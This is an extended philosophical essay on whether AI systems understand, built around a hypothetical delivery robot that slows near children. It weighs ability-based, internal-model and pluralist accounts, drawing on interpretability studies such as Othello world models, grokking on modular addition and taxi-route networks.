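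Ryle's phrase about predecessors raises a difficulty for the delivery robot. He adds that someone with an intelligent capacity "is still learning", and a network whose weights stay fixed after training is not. The robot might cope with wind, rain and moving targets, but yesterday's mistake over a mannequin would not change how it drives today. Training corrected only its errors in copying the operators, so it learned from their performances and not its own. A robot with fixed weights can therefore meet Ryle's standard for handling changed conditions and still fail his standard for learning. Its makers could partly fix this by giving the network access to a record of past deliveries.

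### Degrees, alternatives and reasons

Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle, presents him in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* as trying to break deep-seated habits of thinking about the mind. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argues that competence usually comes first and produces comprehension, contrary to the assumption that comprehension must come first. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, benefits from pushing its host's eggs out of the nest without knowing the reason for doing so. Natural selection produced that competence without any comprehension, and Dennett thinks that comprehension comes in degrees and is built up from such competences.

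Dennett sorts creatures into four grades. The simplest have fixed responses. Others adjust their responses after reward or punishment, others try out an action in imagination before risking it, and people also use thinking tools such as words and numbers. The pavement robot could belong to any of these grades. It might follow a fixed rule, become more careful after near misses, predict what would happen if a child came out from behind the van, or discuss the prediction with an engineer. Dennett would see more understanding at each higher grade, and no single point at which understanding begins.

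The philosophy of science offers a sharper test. According to James Woodward (1997), a good explanation shows that a result was to be expected and also answers "what if things had been different?" questions, by showing how the result would change if the conditions did. One of his examples is an expression for the strength of an electric field, which gives both the actual strength and the strength under other conditions. In a later paper, Woodward adds that people could in principle use explanatory relationships for manipulation and control, and that a generalisation can explain things even if it holds only within a certain domain and has exceptions. A rule about hidden children that works only on pavements might therefore still pass this test.

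Chen and colleagues connect Woodward's test, which concerns explanation, with understanding, meaning the ability to anticipate how changing one part of a system will or will not change the others. Questions about the robot's own mechanics can test this ability, such as how fast it could safely go if the hidden space were further off or the pavement wet. A slower computer that doubled the reaction time to 0.6 s would cut the safe speed for a space 0.6 m ahead from 0.96 m/s to about 0.72 m/s, while painting the van red would not affect the safe speed. A robot can answer all these questions through how it drives, without using language.

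Alison Hills asks for more than this. Her topic is understanding why something is so, which she thinks differs from merely knowing why. A child whose father tells her that faulty wiring burned the house down may know why it burned down, and yet be unable to do anything with the information. Hills holds that a person who understands has the connection between reason and conclusion under control, and she lists six abilities that make up this control. For the conclusion "slow down here" and the reason "a child may be hidden behind that van", they would be the abilities to:

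- follow someone else's explanation of why to slow;
- give the explanation in one's own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reason;
- draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, such as a dog behind a hedge;
- supply the reason, given the conclusion;
- supply the similar reason, given the similar conclusion.

### The checklist on the street

These proposals combine into a single list of checks, which the table applies to two imaginary robots with fixed weights. One robot slows for small upright shapes, and the other slows because children may run out unseen.

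| Check | What the robot would have to do | Slows for small upright shapes | Slows because children may run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on correctly in new cases | Slow for the ball, and keep its speed for the poster and the kneeling adult | Fails | Passes |
| Adjusts to changed conditions | Pass the van more slowly in the rain | Fails | Passes, if it allows for its own braking |
| Learns from its performances | Slow for the mannequin once, then pass it normally the next day | Fails | Fails, unless it keeps a record |
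| Responds to "what if?" | Vary its speed with the distance to the hidden space, but not with the colour of the van | Ignores both | Passes |
| Handles reasons | Explain its slowing, and work out why another robot slowed | Fails | Unsettled by its driving |
| Serves the purpose of the skill | Speed up to catch the falling toddler | Fails | Fails |

The second robot does much better, but it doesn't pass everything, and defenders of the ability account disagree about how much the gaps matter. Ryle wouldn't count it against the robot that it can't explain itself. He mentions a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots and see whether someone else is tying them properly, but probably couldn't describe how to do it. Hills thinks an agent that can't follow or give the explanation doesn't fully understand why.

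Both may be right, because they describe different things. The sailor boy's kind of competence seems enough for understanding when to slow. Understanding why appears to require grasping the reason separately from the act of slowing, so that the robot could use it to interpret another robot's behaviour or to see that the toddler calls for the opposite response. People usually have both kinds of understanding together, but a machine could have one without the other.

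### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models explain things fluently, so they do best on explanation, the check that is hardest for robots. The usual reply is that this fluency isn't evidence of understanding, because engineers trained the models only to predict the next word.

Gary Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, defends them on grounds close to Wittgenstein's. A general-purpose network, with a simple rule for reducing its prediction errors, a way of tracking connections between distant words and a large body of text, has learned to use language. Some linguists deny this because models fail to draw the tree diagrams that one theory of grammar assigns to sentences. Lupyan calls the argument absurd. His five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who can't draw such a tree either, or say what makes a sentence ungrammatical. "What counts is use!"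 he writes. (Ryle made a similar comparison in 1949, between an English child and a foreign scholar who has mastered the theory of English grammar but speaks the language less well.)

Lupyan also reports an informal experiment in which adults and the model GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Judges rated the adults' and GPT-5's sentences about equally meaningless. In other preliminary tests, models trained only to predict the next word struggled to write truly meaningless sentences. They could do so after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that included no judgements about grammar. If this holds up, it is a modest example of a model gaining an ability that its training examples didn't demonstrate.

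He is less convincing when he argues that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users could surely tell competent language from parroting, since people also confided in ELIZA. His better argument is that using language means doing things with it, such as making one's goals clear or persuading somebody, and that models can now do these things. But this supports only the claim that they can use language. On an ability account, talking well about swimming doesn't show that someone can swim, and the same goes for a model that writes well about slowing near children.

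The argument from next-word prediction is meant to refute even the claim about language. Keller and Eisenmann quote a version from David Leslie, who concludes that models join strings of symbols according to how often they occur together, and lack a basic capacity for meaning. The argument is that training rewards only the prediction of words, so a model learns only which words tend to follow which, and that knowing this is not understanding.

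Keller and Eisenmann reject the second step. They compare training with evolution, which selects for things as simple as survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds, because these behaviours help them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network may come to do complicated things because they help it predict words.

Suppose, as an example of how this could happen, that a training text reads, "The robot has a reaction time of 0.3 s, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and has a hidden space 0.9 m ahead, so its highest safe speed in metres per second is". The next item should be 1.25. A network could get this right by storing the sentence. But if the training text contained thousands of such passages, each with different numbers, storing them would use up many weights and wouldn't help with the next one. A network that had learned to do the calculation would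 predict better, even though it was trained only to predict.

The reply therefore works, since a network trained on a simple objective can acquire a rich ability, but whether it does depends a good deal on the data. In the example, prediction favours the calculation only if the text is varied enough for stored answers to fail. The pavement robot's recordings barely separate the three rules for slowing, so a network would gain almost nothing by keeping track of hidden spaces.

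Keller and Eisenmann find a second mistake in the same debate, which is to treat thinking as all or nothing. Critics find a task on which people succeed and models fail, and infer that the models lack the capacity altogether. One group concluded from failures on larger versions of logic puzzles that "reasoning" models do not think. People also differ widely in such capacities, but nobody concludes that the weaker ones do not think. This agrees with Dennett and applies to robots too. A robot that failed the toddler case would still have whatever understanding it had shown with the ball.

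### Right responses with the wrong cause

Wittgenstein describes a man who wants people to believe he can read Russian. He memorizes a sentence and recites it while looking at the printed words. He performs perfectly, but he isn't reading. If understanding is only a matter of performance, the ability account seems to be wrong about this case.

It would do so if it were based on one performance, but an ability covers more than one. The man is lost when given a different page. Ryle treats a drunkard's brilliant chess move in the same way. The spectators put it down to luck because his other moves break the rules and he wouldn't find it again in the same position. A response with the wrong cause would usually be wrong if circumstances changed in some way, as with the robot arms that followed the camera's position and ignored the instruction. Chen and colleagues apply this to their two predictors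 of falling objects. If both are asked about a time that is missing from the look-up table, only the system with the formula can answer. On an ability account that emphasises generalisation, the formula can therefore count as better despite its lower score.

But a system's makers can undermine this defence. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the company trained its robot on posters, mannequins and rolling balls until it passed, passing those tests would no longer be much evidence of understanding. The examiner would need new cases and would have to keep them secret from the engineers.

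Block's machine, which has a stored response for every case, is a harder problem because its behaviour would never reveal a lack of understanding. A follower of Ryle could treat the machine as Ryle treats the clock, and credit the people responsible for its performance. This is sensible, but it makes understanding depend on the origin of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Alternatively, they could say that the machine does understand, and that intuitions about a device too large to build are a poor guide. Neither option is comfortable, and the pure ability account looks wrong, or at least incomplete, as a definition of understanding. It is still almost as useful for judging real robots, since no robot could store a response for every case.

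Suppose a scan showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it. Chen and colleagues suggest that we might be reluctant to say this student understands the law. If so, the right inner cause isn't enough for understanding either, which is a problem for the internal-model account and any other view that ignores ability.

### Rules that agree on every test so far

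Wittgenstein's pupil learns to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he says he went on in the same way. He had taken the instruction as we might take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and every number he had written up to 1000 fitted both rules.

Any finite series has this problem. The numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 fit n² + n − 1, but they also fit

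n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5),

because the added product is zero for each of the first five terms. At the sixth it is 120, so the second formula gives 161 where the first gives 41. Multiplying the product by other numbers gives as many rivals as one likes. Likewise, a robot that passes every case on the checklist might be following the rule about hidden children, or the same rule with an exception for streets paved in red brick.

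Defenders can reply that this problem isn't unique to the ability account, since nobody has tested a human driver on every street either. According to Wittgenstein, looking inside wouldn't solve it, because people can apply any formula found there in more than one way. On his view, a continuation is correct because of a regular practice of using the rule, such as the custom of following signposts, and people show their grasp of the rule in what they do from case to case. Defenders can add that the tests are only evidence of understanding. The understanding itself is the ability, which includes what the robot would do on streets where nobody will ever test it.

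Ryle thinks that a modest number of varied performances is generally enough evidence to settle whether a man can shoot. He seems right about people, but examiners of human drivers rely on much that they never test. They know from long experience with people that someone who brakes for children on grey paving will also brake for them on red brick.

We have no such assurance with networks. The network that braked only when its dashboard light was on had learned a strange rule that still fit its data. Networks are more like another of Wittgenstein's imagined people, who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. An examiner therefore needs more cases to test a robot than to test a person, and should choose cases that distinguish between the rules networks tend to learn. Chen and colleagues note that this gap between observed performance and general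 ability is one reason researchers also look inside a system.

### Thermostats

If understanding is ability and comes in degrees, a thermostat seems to have some. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, and in a sense it even handles one "what if?" question. Searle found it absurd when people talked this way about automatic doors.

One response is to say that understanding begins only where responses vary suitably with many features of the situation. This excludes the thermostat, which has a single-track disposition in Ryle's sense and does nothing that amounts to noticing a mistake or allowing for an open window. Nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies, but Wittgenstein would have accepted that, since he thought the same about the pupil learning to write series of numbers.

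Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, and he explained why this hardly matters. In his essay "True Believers" (1981), he points out that the same control mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The mechanism has so little connection to temperature in particular that saying it has beliefs about the room is barely more than a convenience. But suppose engineers keep extending it, so that it can also detect whether anyone is at home, check the boiler and order fuel. Each addition makes the system harder to use for another job without a redesign, and makes it more natural to say that its states are about this house and its heating.

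The same reasoning applies to the pavement robot. A mechanism that just slows down when a small upright shape appears could also be used to sort bottles on a conveyor belt. But a mechanism that connects balls, vans, wet paving and stopping distances in the right way would have little use except for driving among people who might get hurt.

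## The case that it depends on what the network has built inside

Block's imaginary machine would pass every driving test just by searching a list. Anyone who thinks this means it doesn't understand driving must be judging it by more than its behaviour. On the internal-model account, a system understands something if it has an inner structure that mirrors how the thing works and guides what the system does. Researchers often call such a structure a world model. The delivery robot would understand when to slow near children if its network contained states corresponding to children, hidden spaces and stopping distances, and those states set its speed.

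The fullest statement of this account comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the old idea that to understand something is to see how it hangs together, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a system connects:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, such as a child in a raincoat and a child in a pushchair.
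- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, such as the fact that a child has just gone behind the van.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, such as the one relating speed, braking and distance.

Each tier builds on the one before and corresponds to a kind of structure that researchers can look for in a network. Beckmann and Queloz write about language models, but the VLAs that run many robots inherit much of their machinery.

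### How researchers look inside

Engineers can read every weight in a network and still not know what procedure it follows. Keller and Eisenmann explain the difference with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. With neural networks, researchers know the parts exactly but have to discover the procedure.

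When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Under a widely used hypothesis, a network represents a property as a direction in this space, called a feature, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property.

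A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from this activity. They collect the activity for many images with a child and many without, and the probe learns a direction w and a constant b such that the score

w · x + b

is positive when the activity x came from an image with a child. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the probe learned w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. An image of a child that produced the activity (2, 1) would score 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1. An image of a mannequin that produced (1, −0.5) would score 0.6 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.8.

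A probe only reads the network's activity. In an intervention, researchers change the activity and let the rest of the network run. If they added 1.5 times w to the mannequin's activity, its score would rise to 0.7. If the robot then slowed for the mannequin, that would show that the direction affects the robot's speed. Researchers can also use ablation, which means removing a feature or a component to see what the network can no longer do. By combining these methods, they sometimes identify a circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation.

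### Evidence for a concept

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was hard to isolate because networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the directions that represent them overlap, which is called superposition. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of which must be zero. Each nonzero number tends to stand for one thing, although Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method sometimes picks up statistical artefacts.

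The researchers describe three kinds of evidence that a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge works like a concept. First, the feature was sensitive, responding to the bridge in several languages, in photographs, and in descriptions that did not name it. Second, it was specific. A feature for bridges or landmarks in general would also respond to all of these, but this one reached its strongest activity only for the Golden Gate Bridge. Third, it had a causal role. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

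It must also be possible to misapply a concept. Someone who takes a mannequin for a child misapplies the concept of a child, but a detector of small figures that responds to a mannequin is working correctly. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training can set a standard for what counts as a mistake, because it selects inner states for what they do and so gives them functions they can fail to perform. This argument helps less with the pavement robot, because its training would have selected the same state whether that state tracked children or small upright figures.

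### The Othello board

A network can store fixed facts in its weights. For example, a strong activation of the bridge feature can activate a feature for San Francisco in a later layer. A robot also needs to keep track of things that change, and the classic evidence that networks can do this comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

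In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as E3 or D6, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

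They then trained probes to tell from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes of the kind described above were wrong at least 20% of the time. More complex probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time.

One objection is that a probe shows that information is present, not that the network uses it. When Li and colleagues tested the complex probes on an untrained network, they were wrong about 26% of the time, much less than the 47% error rate from always answering "empty". Even random weights preserve some information about the moves. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar objection about climate models. An expert could find the jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if no variable represented them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

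Interventions are the best answer to this objection. For each of 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 if they had stayed the same. Li and colleagues also altered the activity to match 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have stored responses to them from its training. The average for those boards was 0.06 errors, against 2.59 if the predictions had stayed the same.

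Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that listens to two people calling out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves itself. The players find seeds near its perch, laid out like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that the simple probes had tested for the wrong property. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A square is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's, and a single direction can't capture that either-or condition. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" were right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding one direction to the network's activity then changed the predicted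 moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits.

But they also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer in which it completed its internal board. They suggest it uses a simpler method late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the internal board still changed the moves then, so both methods seem to operate at once. Beckmann and Queloz report later evidence of many narrow rules inside the network, including one that updates certain squares only when a player plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

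*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on the most data, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but when asked for two moves in a row they erred in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases. Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations, so they compared the models' inner states with one another and found them very similar. This suggests that different networks develop much the same structure, but the comparison doesn't test whether they use that structure.

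### Adding on a circle

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz look for a circuit that computes the right answer for a whole class of cases. Their best example is a circuit that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that learned to add on a cycle of 113 numbers, where 0 follows 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and a network saw only some of them in training. It soon got all of those right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect from memorising. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

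The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a circle divided into 113 steps, it turns 55 steps and then another 71. It calculates where this leads with formulas such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and then scores each possible answer c by how close it lies to that point. In simplified form the score is a sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

each with a different frequency k, the number of times the circle winds round in 113 steps. One frequency isn't enough. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 scores 1, but 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. With k = 40, the answer 12 scores −0.61, but the wrong answer 30 scores 0.99. If the network adds the two scores, 13 gets 2, 30 gets 1.58 and 12 gets 0.39. (I chose these two frequencies for illustration, one might say, but any suitable pair behaves alike.) The network that Beckmann and Queloz describe combined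 five frequencies.

The researchers checked this explanation by ablation. At different points in training, they removed the parts of the network that did the circular addition and measured how well it did with memorised answers alone. They then measured how well it did with the circular addition alone. The general method had developed gradually while test accuracy was still low, and accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, which discouraged the network from storing thousands of separate answers. When the researchers left out that penalty, they did not see the same consistent change.

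The network moved from stored answers to a rule that its makers had not supplied. But the arithmetic was small and exact, and the examples contained no misleading patterns like the pavement robot's stretch outside the nursery school. The circuit also stays fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, in contrast to fluid understanding, which would let a system find a new principle while in use. A robot with only the crystallised kind might apply the stopping-distance rule perfectly but never work out a rule for a new hazard.

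Later studies qualify the result without overturning it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reviews evidence that networks trained with different settings can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), multiplication on a cycle seemed to need a messier method than addition only because of the mathematical tool researchers had chosen. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of some base. On a cycle of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers who fail to find a principle in a network may therefore only have looked for it in the wrong form.

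### The taxi map

A network can also appear to have a good model when it does not. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

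Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks' next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. The researchers then applied a stricter test, checking whether the networks allowed the same onward journeys after two routes that ended at the same intersection, and at least some different ones after routes that ended at different intersections. The networks often failed. When the researchers drew the map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks also performed much worse when the taxi was forced to take detours.

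For two years this was a standard example of competent behaviour without a coherent model behind it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) then looked inside one of the networks, trained on random journeys, and reached a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network made the correct final turn in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

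The evidence for streets is weaker. When researchers activated the state for one intersection and gave the network a move, the state for the correct next intersection grew most in 76.6% of cases and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%.

The researchers attribute the impossible streets to interference. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping directions, and on long journeys the signal for the current position fades. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, so the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Test journeys typically began 32 moves from their destination, while training journeys began 9 moves away. In one common type of failure, removing the interference cut the probability the network gave to illegal turns by 80%.

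*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already raised a related concern about the original test. It used shorter journeys in its own evaluation so that errors would more likely reflect a faulty map than difficulty planning far ahead.

The new analysis weakens the inference from impossible directions to an incoherent inner map. But it covers only one of the networks, and two of its three authors are Beckmann and Queloz, so it isn't independent support for their account. It also raises a problem for that account, because the network with the faithful map still made an illegal turn on 25.6% of journeys when forced to take detours. Similarly, a robot could have an accurate model of hidden spaces but lose track of which one it was passing.

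This is why a good inner structure can't be the whole of understanding. Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a world model to affect behaviour implicitly brings in the ability account. It does to some extent, but the requirement seems right, because an inner map that never helped the taxi reach its destination wouldn't amount to understanding.

### Arithmetic by many partial methods

The circular addition came from a small network trained on one task. Large language models do ordinary arithmetic less elegantly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* calls their method a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb that each determine part of an answer. It classifies one neuron, for example, as favouring results from 4 to 6.

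Beckmann and Queloz combine this with other studies of addition. Some mechanisms determine whether the sum is odd or even, or what its last digit is, while others estimate its size. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism puts the answer near 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. Together they favour 95. If the model had only the estimate and the last digit, an estimate of 88 would have favoured 85.

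Such a collection falls between stored answers and a principle. A rule for last digits works for any two whole numbers, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a stored answer. But it isn't addition, and perhaps no single mechanism in the collection is. Someone who thinks understanding requires a unifying principle could therefore say that the model gets sums right without understanding them.

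The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because the modular-addition network also combines partial results, and none of its five frequencies gives a reliable answer alone. But all five carry out the same operation, and together they give the right answer for every pair of numbers. The rules of thumb do different jobs and aren't guaranteed to cover every case. It seems fair to say that the model that uses them partly understands addition, and understands it better the more cases the rules cover and the better they fit together.

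Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised passages to general principles, which run in parallel with little central control. In one study they cite, researchers removed the weights that mattered to only a few inputs and kept those that mattered to many. This suppressed the recitation of memorised text and the recall of facts, but largely preserved logical reasoning.

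A worse mechanism can also override a good one. Beckmann and Queloz describe a circuit that correctly handles the form of simple logical arguments. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content. In the same way, a cruder circuit that speeds the robot up whenever the pavement looks empty might override a circuit for hidden spaces.

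Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but they think people differ from language models in being able to notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They conclude that a language model's success gives us less reason to trust it than the same success would give us to trust a person. This is a high standard, modelled on science, and many good drivers have never looked for the principles behind their braking. But Beckmann and Queloz are right about trust, since a driving record alone can't show whether the robot relies on one sound mechanism or on twenty crude ones that have happened to produce the same results.

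### What to look for in the robot

Researchers have already probed robot models for properties such as mass and fragility. For the pavement robot, they would first look for an internal state that responds to children rather than to small figures in general. It should be active for children in pushchairs, in costumes or half hidden by a hedge, and much weaker for mannequins, posters and kneeling adults. The images would have to come from many streets, or the probe might learn to recognise the pavement outside the nursery school instead of the children.

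The state should also be connected to the right inputs and behavior. When a ball rolls out from behind the van, the state representing a possible hidden child should become active before any child appears. Engineers could then suppress that state and replay the scene. If the robot still slowed just as much, it would be relying on a separate shortcut for balls.

Next they would test whether these states control speed in the right way. Activating the child state on an empty pavement should make the robot slow down. An equally large change in a random direction should not, and engineers would need to check this because some robots might slow in response to any disturbance. A better test would be to change the network's internal estimate of the distance to a hidden space without changing the camera image. If engineers raised the estimate from 0.6 m to 0.9 m, a robot that worked out stopping distances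 should speed up from about 0.96 to 1.25 m/s. If they kept it at 0.6 m and activated a state for wet paving that halved the expected braking, the robot should slow to about 0.75 m/s. A robot that simply slowed down whenever it detected a small figure would make neither change.

These experiments would be much harder in a network with billions of weights than in one that plays Othello, and Keller and Eisenmann say that current methods fall far short of explaining everything language models do, so failing to find the child state would prove little. Finding it would be good evidence that the robot understood when to slow down, but not necessarily why. To show that it understood why, engineers would also need to find a state that tracked the likely harm to the child. They would have to show that this state could make the robot speed up as well as slow down, because a robot whose child state could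 only reduce its speed would still drive slowly past the falling toddler.

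## The case that there is no single answer

Suppose engineers test the delivery robot on a hundred new streets and examine its network, and everyone accepts the results. People could still disagree about whether the robot understands when to slow near children, because they mean different things by "understands". Pluralists hold that several of these meanings are legitimate, so the robot may understand in one sense but not in another.

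Chen and colleagues have built a framework for stating claims about understanding, though they don't argue for any one account of it. Under their framework, every claim should take the form "system S understands target T". "The robot understands children" doesn't specify exactly what S and T are. S could be just the network that produces the movements, or it could include the company's staff. T could be how children move, or why it matters not to hit them.

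A claim also needs an account of what understanding is. Chen and colleagues offer the ability account and the internal-model account, alone or combined, and two requirements that people may add to them. The first is the right history. If an image classifier labels a photograph "class 949", the label is about strawberries only because people gave it to photographs of strawberries when they prepared the training examples. The second is subjective experience, which someone might require for understanding grief but not calculus.

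### Two scientists and a falling object

Chen and colleagues' two programs for predicting how far an object falls show why some disputes survive agreement about the evidence. The look-up table scored 83%, against 76% for the formula

d = ½gt²,

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 m/s². For a fall of two seconds, the formula gives 19.6 m, which is more than the table's figure, measured in air.

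Two imaginary scientists accept both scores. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that the program with the table understands falling objects better. Dr Decode thinks the scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and favours the other program because it contains the relationship between time and distance. Running the test again wouldn't settle their disagreement, since they already agree about the results.

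People disagree about what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. Medicine has a similar distinction. A temperature of 39 °C is part of what a fever is, but it is only evidence of an infection, since paracetamol can end the fever without treating the infection.

The scores also depend on the choice of questions. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and the table has the right distance for 83 of them and no entry for the other 17. If only 50 of the times in a new 100-question test appeared in the table, the table's score would drop to 50%. The formula would still get about 76%, provided the falls were much like the old ones. On the Moon, every entry in the table would be wrong. The formula would need only a new value for g, 1.62 m/s², and would then be almost exactly right because there is almost no air, giving 3.24 m after two seconds.

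If Dr Benchmark counted success on new cases, the two scientists would agree on which program understands more, but not on why. Dr Benchmark would consider success on the Moon part of the understanding, while Dr Decode would consider it evidence of the structure that makes up the understanding.

Someone who cares about history might defend the table because its entries come from real objects falling through real air. For that reason, Chen and colleagues allow that it might understand something narrow, such as how objects fell in those conditions, but they think it would be too generous to say that it understands gravity.

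People are particularly at risk of confusing a test score with the ability it is meant to indicate when they give machines tests designed for humans. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because graduates who do well usually have relevant knowledge, experience and abilities. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but its score doesn't reflect any experience of legal work and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam assesses in people.

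### Which system, and what it understands

To apply the framework to the robot, suppose its movement network handles all the street cases except the falling toddler. Suppose also that engineers have found internal states in the network that track children and hidden spaces and affect the robot's speed, but that the network sets this speed by many separate rules of thumb and no state tracks harm to a child. The network keeps no record of past trips.

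A language model plans the deliveries and sends instructions to the network. It has noted in its log that a girl called Mira often runs out of number 12 after her ball. It can explain why robots should slow down near children, and why one should speed up to catch a falling toddler, but it takes three seconds to respond, too slow to help the toddler. A human operator who knows the street watches through the cameras and can take over at once.

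The table gives the answers on the two core accounts.

| Target | Movement network alone | Network with the language model | Whole system with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, as a reason to slow | Ability: yes. Internal model: yes. | Ability: yes. Internal model: yes. | Yes on both |
| Mira and her habits | Ability: no. Internal model: no. | Ability: yes. Internal model: yes, because of the log. | Yes on both |
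| The rule for slowing | Ability: yes. Internal model: in part, because it uses separate rules of thumb. | Ability: yes. Internal model: in part, unless the language model's version of the rule sets the speed. | Yes on both |
| The reason for the rule | Ability: no. Internal model: no. | Ability: in part, because it can explain the reason but not act on it in time. Internal model: unknown without examining the language model. | Yes on both |

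The right-hand column should be read with some caution. Chen and colleagues distinguish a system that uses outside help from a unit that includes both the system and its helper, in which the understanding need not belong to any one part. The whole unit may understand why children matter only because the operator does. If the company then advertised robots that understand this, it would be crediting the robots with the operator's understanding.

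One also cannot predict how well a combination will perform by examining its parts separately. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, citing two medical trials. In the earlier one, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, which was not significant. The later trial used the same cases and, according to Lin, the same model, but with a new procedure in which the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Similarly, an operator and a language model could both understand the reason for slowing and still drive badly together.

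A requirement about history would affect Mira's row most. Suppose a girl across town has exactly the same habits as Mira, and the robot would have the same log if it had met her instead. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI therapist has treated only one of two patients called Alex. If it seems right that the therapist understands only the Alex it has treated, then the robot understands only Mira, even though its abilities and internal states would work equally well with either girl.

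If understanding requires experience, the operator might be the only part of the system that could understand the reason for slowing down, since they may have been frightened for a child.

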